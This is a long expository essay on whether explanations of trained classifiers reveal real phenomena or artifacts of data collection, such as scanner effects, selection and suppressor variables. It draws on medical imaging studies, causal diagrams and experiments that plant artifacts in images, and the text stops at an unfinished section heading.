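# Telling whether a model explanation reveals the world or the data collection process

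## Model explanations and the marks that data collection leaves

A model explanation is an account of what a trained model relies on to make its predictions. Researchers who train models on images, recordings or tables often use these explanations as a source of hypotheses about nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists examples from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, medicine, economics and the earth sciences. Suppose a hospital trains a model that predicts a disease well from photographs of the eye, and the explanation highlights a bright patch on the iris. The patch may be a deposit in the tissue, which could be a new sign of the disease. It could equally be the reflection of a flash used only at the clinic that treated most of the patients with the disease. In both cases the explanation is faithful,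 meaning that it correctly reports what the model computes, but it doesn't show whether the patch comes from the disease or the photography, or how a researcher could find out.

Researchers face the same uncertainty with real results. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers did not expect to find that fragment length dominated the model's decisions. They list as a limitation that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's only because it correlates with some other difference between the people with the disease and the people without it. As Oh and Jin argue, an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough to rule that out.

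### How a discovery study runs

Researchers collect examples labelled with an outcome, such as photographs with diagnoses. They train a classifier, a model that gives each example a score for belonging to a class, on some of these examples and test it on held-out cases, which were not used in training. If it does well, they extract an explanation and use it to form a hypothesis about the world. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, followed this sequence for eight prediction tasks on photographs of the front of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. They explained only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, reasoning that a weaker classifier might not have learned anything relevant to the task.

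AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph of true against false alarms. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three patients receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy people receive 0.6 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the AUC would be the same if the patients ranked higher because of the camera flash.

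The collection process leaves marks in the data when researchers gather it, and no later step reliably removes them. Training adjusts the classifier to make fewer errors, and using a flash that correlates with the diagnosis reduces errors just as well as using a deposit in the iris. Better training does not solve this problem. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a causal analysis of medical image datasets, distinguishes the errors that imperfect models introduce from dataset bias, which even a model with no errors on its training data would reproduce.

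A held-out test offers less protection than it seems to, because researchers usually create the test set by splitting a single collection, so both parts come from the same cameras, clinics and admission rules. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that performance on such a test set often does not represent performance on new clinical data. A high AUC shows that the images contain information about the outcome, but not where that information came from.

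Extracting the explanation can introduce effects of data collection a second time. Lang and colleagues trained the image generator behind their explanations on the same pictures as the classifier, so it could learn to draw differences in exposure and camera angle as well as anatomy. Researchers also depend on what they know about their data when they turn the explanation into a hypothesis. Someone who does not know that the two clinics had different cameras is unlikely to think of the flash as a cause. Castro and colleagues want researchers to record the device and its vendor, the number of sites, the rules for including subjects and the method of annotation. They argue that it is generally impossible to work out what caused what without such background.

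### What an explanation consists of

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. For a table of blood values, each variable gets a score. For an image, each pixel or region gets one, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. A heatmap shows where the important regions are, but Lang and colleagues point out that it does not usually show which property of a highlighted region matters, such as its texture, shape or size.

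The regions that a heatmap highlights sometimes give readers good reason to suspect that a model relies on an artifact of data collection. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined disease classifiers for a technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. When the scanner correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, the heatmaps shifted from the middle of the tissue towards the area above the skin and the edges of the image, where scanner noise is easiest to see. Readers can't rely on location in this way when the artifact and the tissue overlap. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks still used, found this problem in photographs of the retina, where a model could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. A flash reflected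 from the iris and a deposit in the iris would produce much the same heatmap.

A counterfactual image is a generated copy of an image with one attribute changed, along with a measurement of how much the change shifts the model's prediction. Lang and colleagues built a generator whose internal coordinates each tend to control one visual property. They raised and lowered every coordinate, recorded the effect on the classifier's output, and displayed each of the coordinates with the largest effects as a pair of images. A viewer can see a vein in the retina widen while the rest of the image barely changes. Someone still has to describe the change in words, and the experts who looked at these images could not always do so. Changing a coordinate too much can also make an eye or a chest look unreal.

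A further family of methods works on activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and prediction. A linear probe is a small model that researchers train on those numbers to predict a property they have named beforehand. Its output is a measure of how well the activations encode that property. A sparse autoencoder requires no named property. It learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It first computes feature scores f = ReLU(W(x − b)), where W and b are learned weights and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then reconstructs the activations as x̂ = Vf + b, with V a second set of learned weights, and training minimises

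‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) grows as more features become active, and λ sets how heavily S(f) counts, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on a general-purpose vision model. Each feature yields a score for every image, a map of where in the image it is active, and a set of example images in which it is strongest. They ranked the features by how well each separated two butterfly subspecies, using a rescaled AUC, 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for chance-level separation and 1 for complete separation. High-ranking features matched marks that specialists already use to tell the subspecies apart. This is encouraging, but a search for unknown marks would lack this check.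 If photographers had used flash for only one subspecies, features that respond to flash would rank just as high.

Goodfire used probes to show that the Alzheimer's model's activations encode the length of a DNA fragment and its methylation, a chemical modification of the DNA. The probes did not show which of the two the model uses. Goodfire then combined a sparse autoencoder with attribution and traced most of the model's classification performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

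### Four kinds of collection artifact

A collection artifact is a pattern that comes from how people acquired, selected, labelled or processed the data, not from the thing under study.

Acquisition covers the device, the lighting, the angle and the settings. Bender and colleagues found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors among four scanners of the same make and model. They corrected the patient images, which came from two of the scanners, for known defects, but a classifier could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of tissue three millimetres square at a single wavelength, it reached 0.74. Correcting an image until it looks right to a person therefore may not remove all traces of the device.

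Selection concerns who or what enters the data. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious. Castro and colleagues observe that a collection of biopsied lesions therefore does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

Labelling means deciding what outcome each case has. According to Castro and colleagues, a model trained on brain tumour outlines that radiologists drew by hand learns to reproduce the radiologists' way of drawing. They also point out that many datasets take their labels from written radiology reports, which radiologists may have based partly on blood tests that are not in the image.

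Processing is what happens to a specimen or file after it is collected, including chemical preparation, cleaning and normalisation (rescaling measurements to make them comparable). If a laboratory normalises patients and healthy controls separately, the calculation itself can create a difference between them. In tissue slides, differences in fixation, staining and scanning leave a signature of the institution that supplied the tissue. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes how this signature can dominate the internal representations of large pathology models, even after researchers standardise the stain colours.

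The same measurement can reflect an artifact in one part of its range and biology in another. Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, studied the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood of cancer patients. Some of the blood came from a hospital near the laboratory and stood at room temperature for at most six hours; the rest travelled from other cities for up to a day. An excess of long fragments, between one and four thousand DNA letters, appeared in more than 40% of the samples that had waited 6 to 24 hours and in none that the laboratory had processed quickly. Blood cells had released this DNA in the tube. Unusually short fragments, under 145 letters, had a different origin, and Berman and colleagues connect them with inflammation in the patient. A researcher who finds that a model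 relies on fragment length therefore has to know which lengths it uses and how long the blood stood.

### How an artifact comes to predict an outcome

An artifact misleads a discovery study only if it correlates with the outcome. The scanners' marks were present throughout the patient images of Bender and colleagues, but disease classifiers performed about equally well on both scanners when trained on data in which scanner and diagnosis were unrelated.

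One such tie is a confounder, a factor that influences both the input feature and the outcome and so links them without one causing the other. Sex and age are probably confounders in the finding by Lang and colleagues that thicker eyeliner raised a classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin. In the invented case of the flash, if illness sends people to one particular clinic and that clinic uses a flash, then the disease does cause the bright patch, through the referral. Many researchers would call the clinic a confounder too, but the example shows that a disease can cause a feature that has nothing to do with the body.

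A selection effect is an association that appears or disappears because only some cases entered the data. Now suppose the patch on the iris is a harmless deposit, unrelated to the disease. Among 400 people, 100 have both the patch and the disease, 100 have only the patch, 100 have only the disease and 100 have neither. A study recruits from an eye clinic, which people visit if they have the disease or if the patch worries them, so the 100 with neither are missing from the data. Among the remaining 300, everyone without a patch is ill, but only half of those with a patch are. A model trained on these data would learn to treat a clear iris as a sign of disease, and it would pass a held-out test from the same clinic.

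Lang and colleagues suspected a selection effect in real data. A pale ring around the cornea and high long-term blood sugar both become more common with age, but the ring made their classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been the healthier ones. An expert panel proposed this explanation, but the study did not test it.

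A shortcut is a collection artifact or other incidental pattern that a model uses in place of the intended signal. *RoentMod* lists markers that differ between hospitals or wards, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes, among the established sources of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The taxonomy *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites an earlier description of a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. Whether a pattern is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the researchers wanted the model to do. For example, a pacemaker is fairly good evidence that a patient has heart trouble, but it shows little about what a diseased heart looks like.

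### Real associations that are not biology

Whether an association reveals the world or an artifact sometimes depends on the claim it is used to support. One classifier in the study by Lang and colleagues used the exposure of a chest X-ray to decide whether the image was abnormal. The expert panel hypothesized that staff often take portable X-rays of sicker patients in their hospital beds, and that these images vary more in exposure. If so, the association between exposure and abnormality is a fact about those hospitals, and a model that uses it may predict well wherever staff follow the same routine. But the association does not support the claim that disease changes how the chest absorbs X-rays.

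The difficulty remains even when the feature is part of the body. A second classifier, which predicted self-reported race from chest X-rays, responded to bones that stood out more. Earlier studies had reported differences in bone density between racial groups, so the model may well have used real anatomy. The panel still declined to infer a biological difference between races, because race is a social category and because environmental exposures, which the dataset did not record, can affect bone.

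Researchers need to decide which claim they are making before they test a model-derived hypothesis, because the same result can support one claim without supporting another. If a second hospital with the same bedside routine found the same link between exposure and abnormality, that would support the claim about hospital practice but not the claim about the disease.

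## Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation do not settle the question

Suppose a researcher has decided to make a claim about a disease, not about hospital practice. The evidence so far is a model that predicts the disease well and a faithful explanation of that model. Oh and Jin argue that the explanation would not amount to a description of the disease, even if the model never made an error and the explanation left nothing out.

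### The chain from phenomenon to explanation

Oh and Jin write f for the phenomenon, meaning the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Training selects a model h∗ that approximates f. An explanation method E then produces an explanation g∗ = E(h∗), which approximates the model. They draw the chain as

f ← h∗ ← g∗

where each arrow runs from an approximation to its target.

Researchers check the link between h∗ and f by comparing predictions with outcomes. They check the link between g∗ and h∗ by comparing the explanation with the model, for instance by deleting the features the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse. Neither check uses information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so neither can show whether the model works in the same way.

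The checks also support different kinds of belief. A record of accurate predictions gives a scientist some reason to believe the next prediction. A faithful explanation describes a piece of software. Saying that a feature belongs to the mechanism of a disease is a claim about how the disease is organised, and Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation together do not justify that claim.

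A model can agree with a phenomenon on every possible input and still work differently, because many procedures can compute the same function. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan describes two programs for computing factorials. One sets up all the multiplications before working any of them out, while the other keeps a running product as it counts. Both give 5,040 for 7!, and nobody could tell from the answers which program was running. If nature worked like one program and the model like the other, the model would be perfectly accurate and its explanation could be perfectly faithful, but a scientist who took the explanation for an account of nature would be wrong. Networks that predict orbits without having learned the right law are a more realistic example.

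If the model happened to work as nature does, the scientist's belief would be true, but she would have the same evidence as a colleague whose model worked differently and whose belief was false. Oh and Jin conclude that she would be right by luck.

One reply is to build the known causal steps into the model's structure, so that it can compute its answer only through matching steps. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the phenomenon. But the researchers supplied that structure and did not learn it from the model. The structure also does not constrain how the model computes each step.

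How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The strong reading, as Oh and Jin call it, is that the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. They reject this reading for any claim that rests on accuracy and faithfulness alone. The weak reading is that the explanation shows how the phenomenon might work, which makes it a candidate worth testing.

Even the weak reading needs something from outside the chain, because a description of a model does not distinguish features of the phenomenon from useful artifacts of the training data. Oh and Jin require that the description fit into existing theory, agree with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or be open to a test on the phenomenon itself. The last condition is fairly easy to meet. A description that cites the bright patch on the iris meets it as soon as someone proposes photographing the same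 eyes without a flash.

### Two worlds with identical data

A small example shows why better explanation methods would not help. A hospital has 1,000 images, one each from 500 patients with a disease and 500 healthy people. The images are bright for 400 of the sick patients and 100 of the healthy people, so 80% of the bright images come from sick patients, compared with 20% of the dark ones. Nothing else in the images is related to the diagnosis.

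In the "tissue world", the disease brightens the tissue, and the hospital assigns patients to its two scanners without regard to their health. In the "scanner world", the disease has no effect on the tissue. Scanner 1 makes every image dark, and scanner 2 makes every image bright. The hospital sends 80% of its sick patients to scanner 2 because it is next to the emergency ward. It sends 20% of the healthy people to the same scanner.

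In either world, a well-trained classifier gives bright images a score of 0.8 and dark images a score of 0.2. Among all pairs of one sick and one healthy person, the sick person has the higher score in 64% and the same score in 32%. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which just meets the threshold Lang and colleagues set.

Write D for the images and labels, T for the training procedure and E for the explanation method, which may use the data as well as the model. The explanation is then

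g∗ = E(T(D), D).

Both worlds supply the same D, so both yield the same g∗. Fresh samples would vary by chance, but in the same way in both worlds. Heatmaps, counterfactual images, sparse autoencoders and any future method therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds if they work only from the images and labels. Collecting more images under the same routine does not help either.

The worlds do differ in a variable that D leaves out, which is the scanner.

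| Scanner and image | Tissue world: sick | Tissue world: healthy | Scanner world: sick | Scanner world: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1, bright | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner 1, dark | 50 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Scanner 2, bright | 200 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| Scanner 2, dark | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

In the tissue world, 80% of the bright images from each scanner come from sick patients. In the scanner world, all images from one scanner are equally bright, so once the researcher knows which scanner took an image, its brightness gives no further information about whether the patient is sick.

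Knowing which scanner took each image does not always settle the question. At another hospital, the disease might actually brighten the tissue, and a nurse might take a quick preliminary image of everyone and send the people with bright tissue to scanner 2. That hospital's records would match those of the scanner world in every cell of the table, so the researcher also has to know how the staff assigned patients to scanners.

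An intervention such as scanning the same patients on both machines would show whether the brightness comes from the tissue or the scanner, because only brightness from the scanner would change with the machine. Castro and colleagues make the same point about scans and referrals. It would be hard to tell from a list of scans and referral decisions which influenced the other, but experiments that changed either one could reveal it.

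Oh and Jin describe a harder case, in which the observation needed to settle the question never occurs on its own. Suppose that in every hospital, sick patients lie on the table in one posture and healthy people in another. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will make identical predictions, so both will pass every external validation. A sick patient in the healthy posture would distinguish them, but no dataset contains one. Researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that images everyone in the same posture. Either approach requires knowledge of the disease or the ward that did not come from the model.

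### Drawing the collection process

Researchers can make their assumptions about data collection explicit in a causal diagram. An arrow from one variable to another means that forcing a change in the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Castro and colleagues stress that leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption too, because it rules out any direct effect.

The diagram for the tissue world is disease → brightness. The diagram for the scanner world is disease → scanner → brightness, since illness decides which scanner a patient goes to. Confounding by site looks different. Suppose a specialist centre attracts sick patients and also happens to own a scanner that takes bright images, while a general clinic sees healthier people and has a darker scanner. The diagram is then

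disease ← site → brightness.

No arrow leads from the disease to the image, but the two are associated through the site.

The diagrams for the scanner world and for confounding by site both imply that disease and brightness are associated overall, but not among patients from the same scanner or site. Data of this kind cannot show which diagram is right. A researcher who only wants to know whether the disease changes the tissue may not need to choose between them, because comparing patients within each scanner or site removes the misleading association in both cases. This works only if nobody assigned the patients by how their tissue looked, as the nurse did.

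Selection has the arrows pointing inward:

disease → inclusion ← brightness.

Suppose disease and brightness are unrelated among 1,600 people, with 400 in each combination of sick or healthy and bright or dark. A doctor building a teaching archive believes the disease makes images bright, so she keeps every case that fits this belief and one in four of the others. Her archive contains 400 bright and 100 dark images from sick people, and 100 bright and 400 dark images from healthy people. These are the same counts as in the tissue world and the scanner world. Castro and colleagues list curated benchmark datasets among their examples of selection that depends on both the image and the diagnosis.

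Selection on only one of them has milder effects. If the doctor had dropped images for their quality alone, the share of sick patients among images of a given appearance would have stayed the same. If she had kept all the sick patients and one in four healthy people, whatever their images looked like, 80% of both the bright and the dark images would have come from sick patients, so brightness would not have predicted disease.

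*No Fair Lunch* presents pairs of medical examples and argues that observational data alone cannot distinguish the causal structures within each pair. In one pair, disease is more common in some groups than in others. Older people in a set of brain scans have more Alzheimer's disease because age is a risk factor. In a set of skin images, racial groups differ in how often a biopsy finds disease because they have unequal access to the clinics that supplied the images. The paper recommends letting a model use age in the brain scans but not race in the skin images. The reasons for this difference come from knowledge of ageing and healthcare that a researcher could not get from the images.

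### When a model uses an artifact to cancel it

So far it may seem that an artifact in an explanation is at least a sure sign of a bad prediction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that it is not. They consider a recording of brain activity with two channels. One picks up the signal of interest, z, mixed with a distractor, d, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the distractor:

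x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

Suppose that z and d are unrelated and that both average zero. A linear model predicts z as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Substituting for x₁ and x₂ gives

w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)d,

so the average squared error is

(1 − w₁)² Var(z) + (w₁ + w₂)² Var(d).

Both terms are zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model subtracts the second channel from the first and recovers z exactly. The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ contains no information about z.

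Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of a lesion, which depends on both the disease and the exposure, and x₂ the brightness of a blank border, which depends only on the exposure. If the disease contributes 3 units and the exposure 5, the lesion measures 8 and the border 5, and subtracting the border from the lesion gives 3, the disease's contribution. A map of the weights would mark the border as strongly as the lesion. The model uses the border to remove the effect of the exposure, but a reader of the map might suspect a shortcut.

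The uninformative channel can even receive the larger weight. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class and the other has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

More elaborate explanation methods have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists popular methods that give importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and counterfactual explanations. Its medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. An explanation would then list age as important, and a reader could easily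 mistake it for a risk factor.

Common tests of faithfulness do not catch the mistake of inferring that the photograph's border is related to the disease. If a researcher deletes the border, the predictions get worse, but this shows only that the model relies on the border.

Suppressors also make edited images harder to interpret. If the photographer raises the exposure from 5 to 7, the lesion measures 10 and the border 7, so the prediction is still 3. If someone edits only the border to 7, the prediction falls to 8 − 7 = 1. The edit shows that the model responds to the border, but this camera would not have recorded that combination of lesion and border for this patient. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

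*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders in practice. An analyst can often tell them apart from the data, because a suppressor on its own has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing a linear model's weights with the covariance between each channel and the model's output. In the two-channel example, the output equals z, so the covariance is Var(z) for x₁ and zero for x₂, and the suppressor drops out of the explanation.

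This correction removes features that have no association with the outcome, but it does not show where an association comes from. In the scanner world, brightness would pass because it is associated with the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues therefore treat association with the outcome as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be important.

### The case for learning about the world from models

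Scientists do learn from models that they only partly understand. Sullivan argues that the main limit on this learning is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She starts from a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of residents move around a board until at least 30% of each resident's neighbours are of the same kind. The board ends up segregated, which showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. Whether it does arise that way was a separate question, and answering it required better evidence about people rather than a better understanding of the simulation. Surveys of real populations provided some limited evidence only years later.

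She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a mole needs attention. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did not distinguish the people who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She still values it as a source of correlations for researchers to investigate.

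The last network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five pictures of each person. Its developers said the result supported a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. The network's high accuracy does not establish a link between its predictions and the hormones.

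Oh and Jin also consider an objection from reliabilism, which they associate with the philosopher Juan Durán. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. People trust thermometers for much the same reason. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about mechanism. By that standard, a doctor in the scanner world may trust the classifier's predictions without concluding that the disease brightens tissue.

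Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the most precise account of what researchers can infer. They distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and start from the scientific question instead of the explanation method. Their example is the relation between Portuguese pupils' grades in mathematics, Y, and in Portuguese, X_p. A neural network predicts the mathematics grade from all the available facts about a pupil, X. The best possible predictor under squared error, m(X), is the average mathematics grade of pupils with those characteristics. The answer to the question then follows from

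E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p].

The researcher averages the model's predictions for pupils with a given Portuguese grade. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this works when the best possible predictor contains the answer to the question, the trained model comes close to that predictor, and there is enough data to estimate the average. In their example, the estimate is trustworthy for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, but few pupils have grades outside that range. Confidence intervals that cover errors in the model as well as in the averaging also require that the training method finds the best predictor on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge researchers cannot test.

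This approach handles the suppressor correctly. Among photographs with the same border brightness, the average of the predictions x₁ − x₂ is the average of z, whatever that brightness is. The method therefore shows no relation between the border and the disease. A method that changed x₂ while holding x₁ fixed would show the prediction falling by one unit for every unit increase in border brightness.

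Freiesleben and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, their approach reveals associations, not causes. In the tissue world, the scanner world and the teaching archive, it would correctly show that 80% of bright images come from sick patients.

### Where the parties disagree

Nobody in this debate holds that accuracy and faithfulness are enough to establish a mechanism. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a phenomenon by random variables and treat the data as draws from the joint distribution of those variables, so for them an association in that distribution already counts as knowledge of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin reserve "structure" for causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation and exclude regularities that only help prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining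 "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, avoid some of the confusion by calling a model interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, and explainable if they can also connect those workings to knowledge of the physical system. They require both for a scientific discovery.

The choice of definition matters in practice when selection is involved. Freiesleben and colleagues' method would estimate the joint distribution of the doctor's archive well, but the association between brightness and disease exists only in the archive. A researcher who treats it as a property of the patients must assume that the archive represents them, and anyone who suspects a collection artifact doubts that assumption.

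Sullivan disagrees more deeply with Oh and Jin about what a model contributes once outside evidence has established the link. Sullivan holds that the model then explains the phenomenon, and that the new evidence does not replace it. In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she argues that models can succeed as highly idealised toy models even though they do not resemble their targets. Oh and Jin see this as a concession, because if a model can provide understanding without resembling its target, the understanding must depend on something other than the model's accuracy.

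Oh and Jin have the stronger case on how to decide whether a feature is a collection artifact. If researchers scan the same patients on both machines and find that brightness stays with the patient, that experiment is the evidence for their claim about the tissue. It would be equally good evidence if a doctor had suggested brightness instead of the model. The model may still have been essential, because without it nobody might have thought to test brightness out of thousands of features.

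Sullivan's melanoma example raises the harder question of how far existing knowledge can replace a new experiment. Doctors know that a mole's colour and outline are related to cancer, which is good evidence for a network that uses them. If the clinic had placed a ruler next to the moles that worried its doctors, a network could use the ruler instead, and the same medical knowledge would not support it. Sullivan says that newly discovered patterns contribute more to understanding after further investigation, but she leaves each scientific field to decide how much evidence is enough. Oh and Jin leave open what counts as good corroboration.

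## Experiments in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers test explanation methods in settings where they have created the truth themselves. A doctor cannot check an explanation of a classifier this way, because she is still trying to find out the truth about the disease. Researchers paste an artifact into real images, or simulate a world whose laws they have written, and train a model on the result. Then they apply an explanation method and compare its output with what they know is there. Other experiments use an untrained network, so any account of what it learned must be wrong.

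### Planting an artifact

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from conflicting findings. Published demonstrations had used explanations to expose shortcuts, such as a network's reliance on background snow to recognise wolves. In user studies, however, people struggled to find shortcuts with similar tools.

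The experiments used hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of development, knee X-rays labelled with a grade of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added one artifact to the training images of a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked the children who had not reached puberty.

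A network may not rely on a planted artifact, so the experimenters measured its reliance directly. They took clean images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and counted how often the prediction switched to the artifact's class. They classified a network as an artifact model if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as a clean model if they switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

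Four of the explanation methods produced heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity of pairs of heatmaps with an index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
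|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact model on images with the artifact; an ideal map that marks only the artifact | The method finds the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Artifact model and clean model, both on clean images | Clean images give no warning | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Artifact model and clean model, both on images with the artifact | The method raises false alarms | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

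The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but barely located the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the model relied on a shortcut. Guided backpropagation located the tag best but also had the highest false-alarm score.

### Suspected and unsuspected artifacts

The other two families of methods depend even more on what the user already suspects. In concept testing, the user collects example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and measures how strongly a class score responds when the network's activations move in the direction that represents the concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the artifacts, this method revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the artifact models looked like the clean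 ones.

The remaining method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the image being explained has a tag, the training images that most influence an artifact model's prediction tend to have tags too. But the user has to choose a tagged image and notice what the results have in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a method that cuts images into segments and proposes its own concepts, so users would not need to suspect a particular signal beforehand. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

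They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who did not know about the possible artifacts, the median rating for an artifact model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who knew about the possible artifacts, only those given concept tests rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

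The heatmap results are less clear for unsuspected artifacts. On clean images, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the study's own scale, so the artifact had changed the heatmaps even where it was absent. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a measure of such differences that researchers can compare across all types of explanation. Its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for unknown artifacts. But a researcher with an artifact model usually has no matching clean model to compare it with, so a measure of the difference between the two is of limited use.

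### Counterfactual images of a planted shortcut

More recent experiments with counterfactual images can detect weaker reliance on an artifact. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, planted a correlation between fluid around the lungs and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest (front to back or back to front). They trained classifiers to detect the fluid, varying the correlation across ten strengths. They then generated a copy of each image as it might have looked if taken from the other direction, and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed.

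The rate rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers, so it did little to reveal the reliance on the correlation. Adding counterfactual images to the training data reduced that reliance. In that comparison, the rate under the strongest correlation was 11.5% with the added images and 59.3% without them.

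In a separate evaluation of the generator, another classifier recovered the original fluid status from only about 73% of the images whose view had changed. Some of the changed predictions may therefore reflect accidental changes to the fluid. Such changes could account for the 11% at the start, but they do not readily explain why the rate kept rising as the planted correlation grew stronger.

Xing and colleagues could run this test because they had named the view as a variable and had a label for it in every image. Their method cannot vary an artifact that nobody has recorded. Other generators, such as the one Lang and colleagues built, search for any change that alters the prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets a demanding standard for such a search, under which each image should have varied counterfactuals that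 together reveal all the features the model uses, and each counterfactual should ideally change only one concept. If the search misses an artifact, the results will look the same as if the model had ignored it.

Heatmaps have a more practical cost. According to *RoentMod*, experts have to review large sets of them by hand to identify shortcuts.

### Whether planted artifacts resemble real ones

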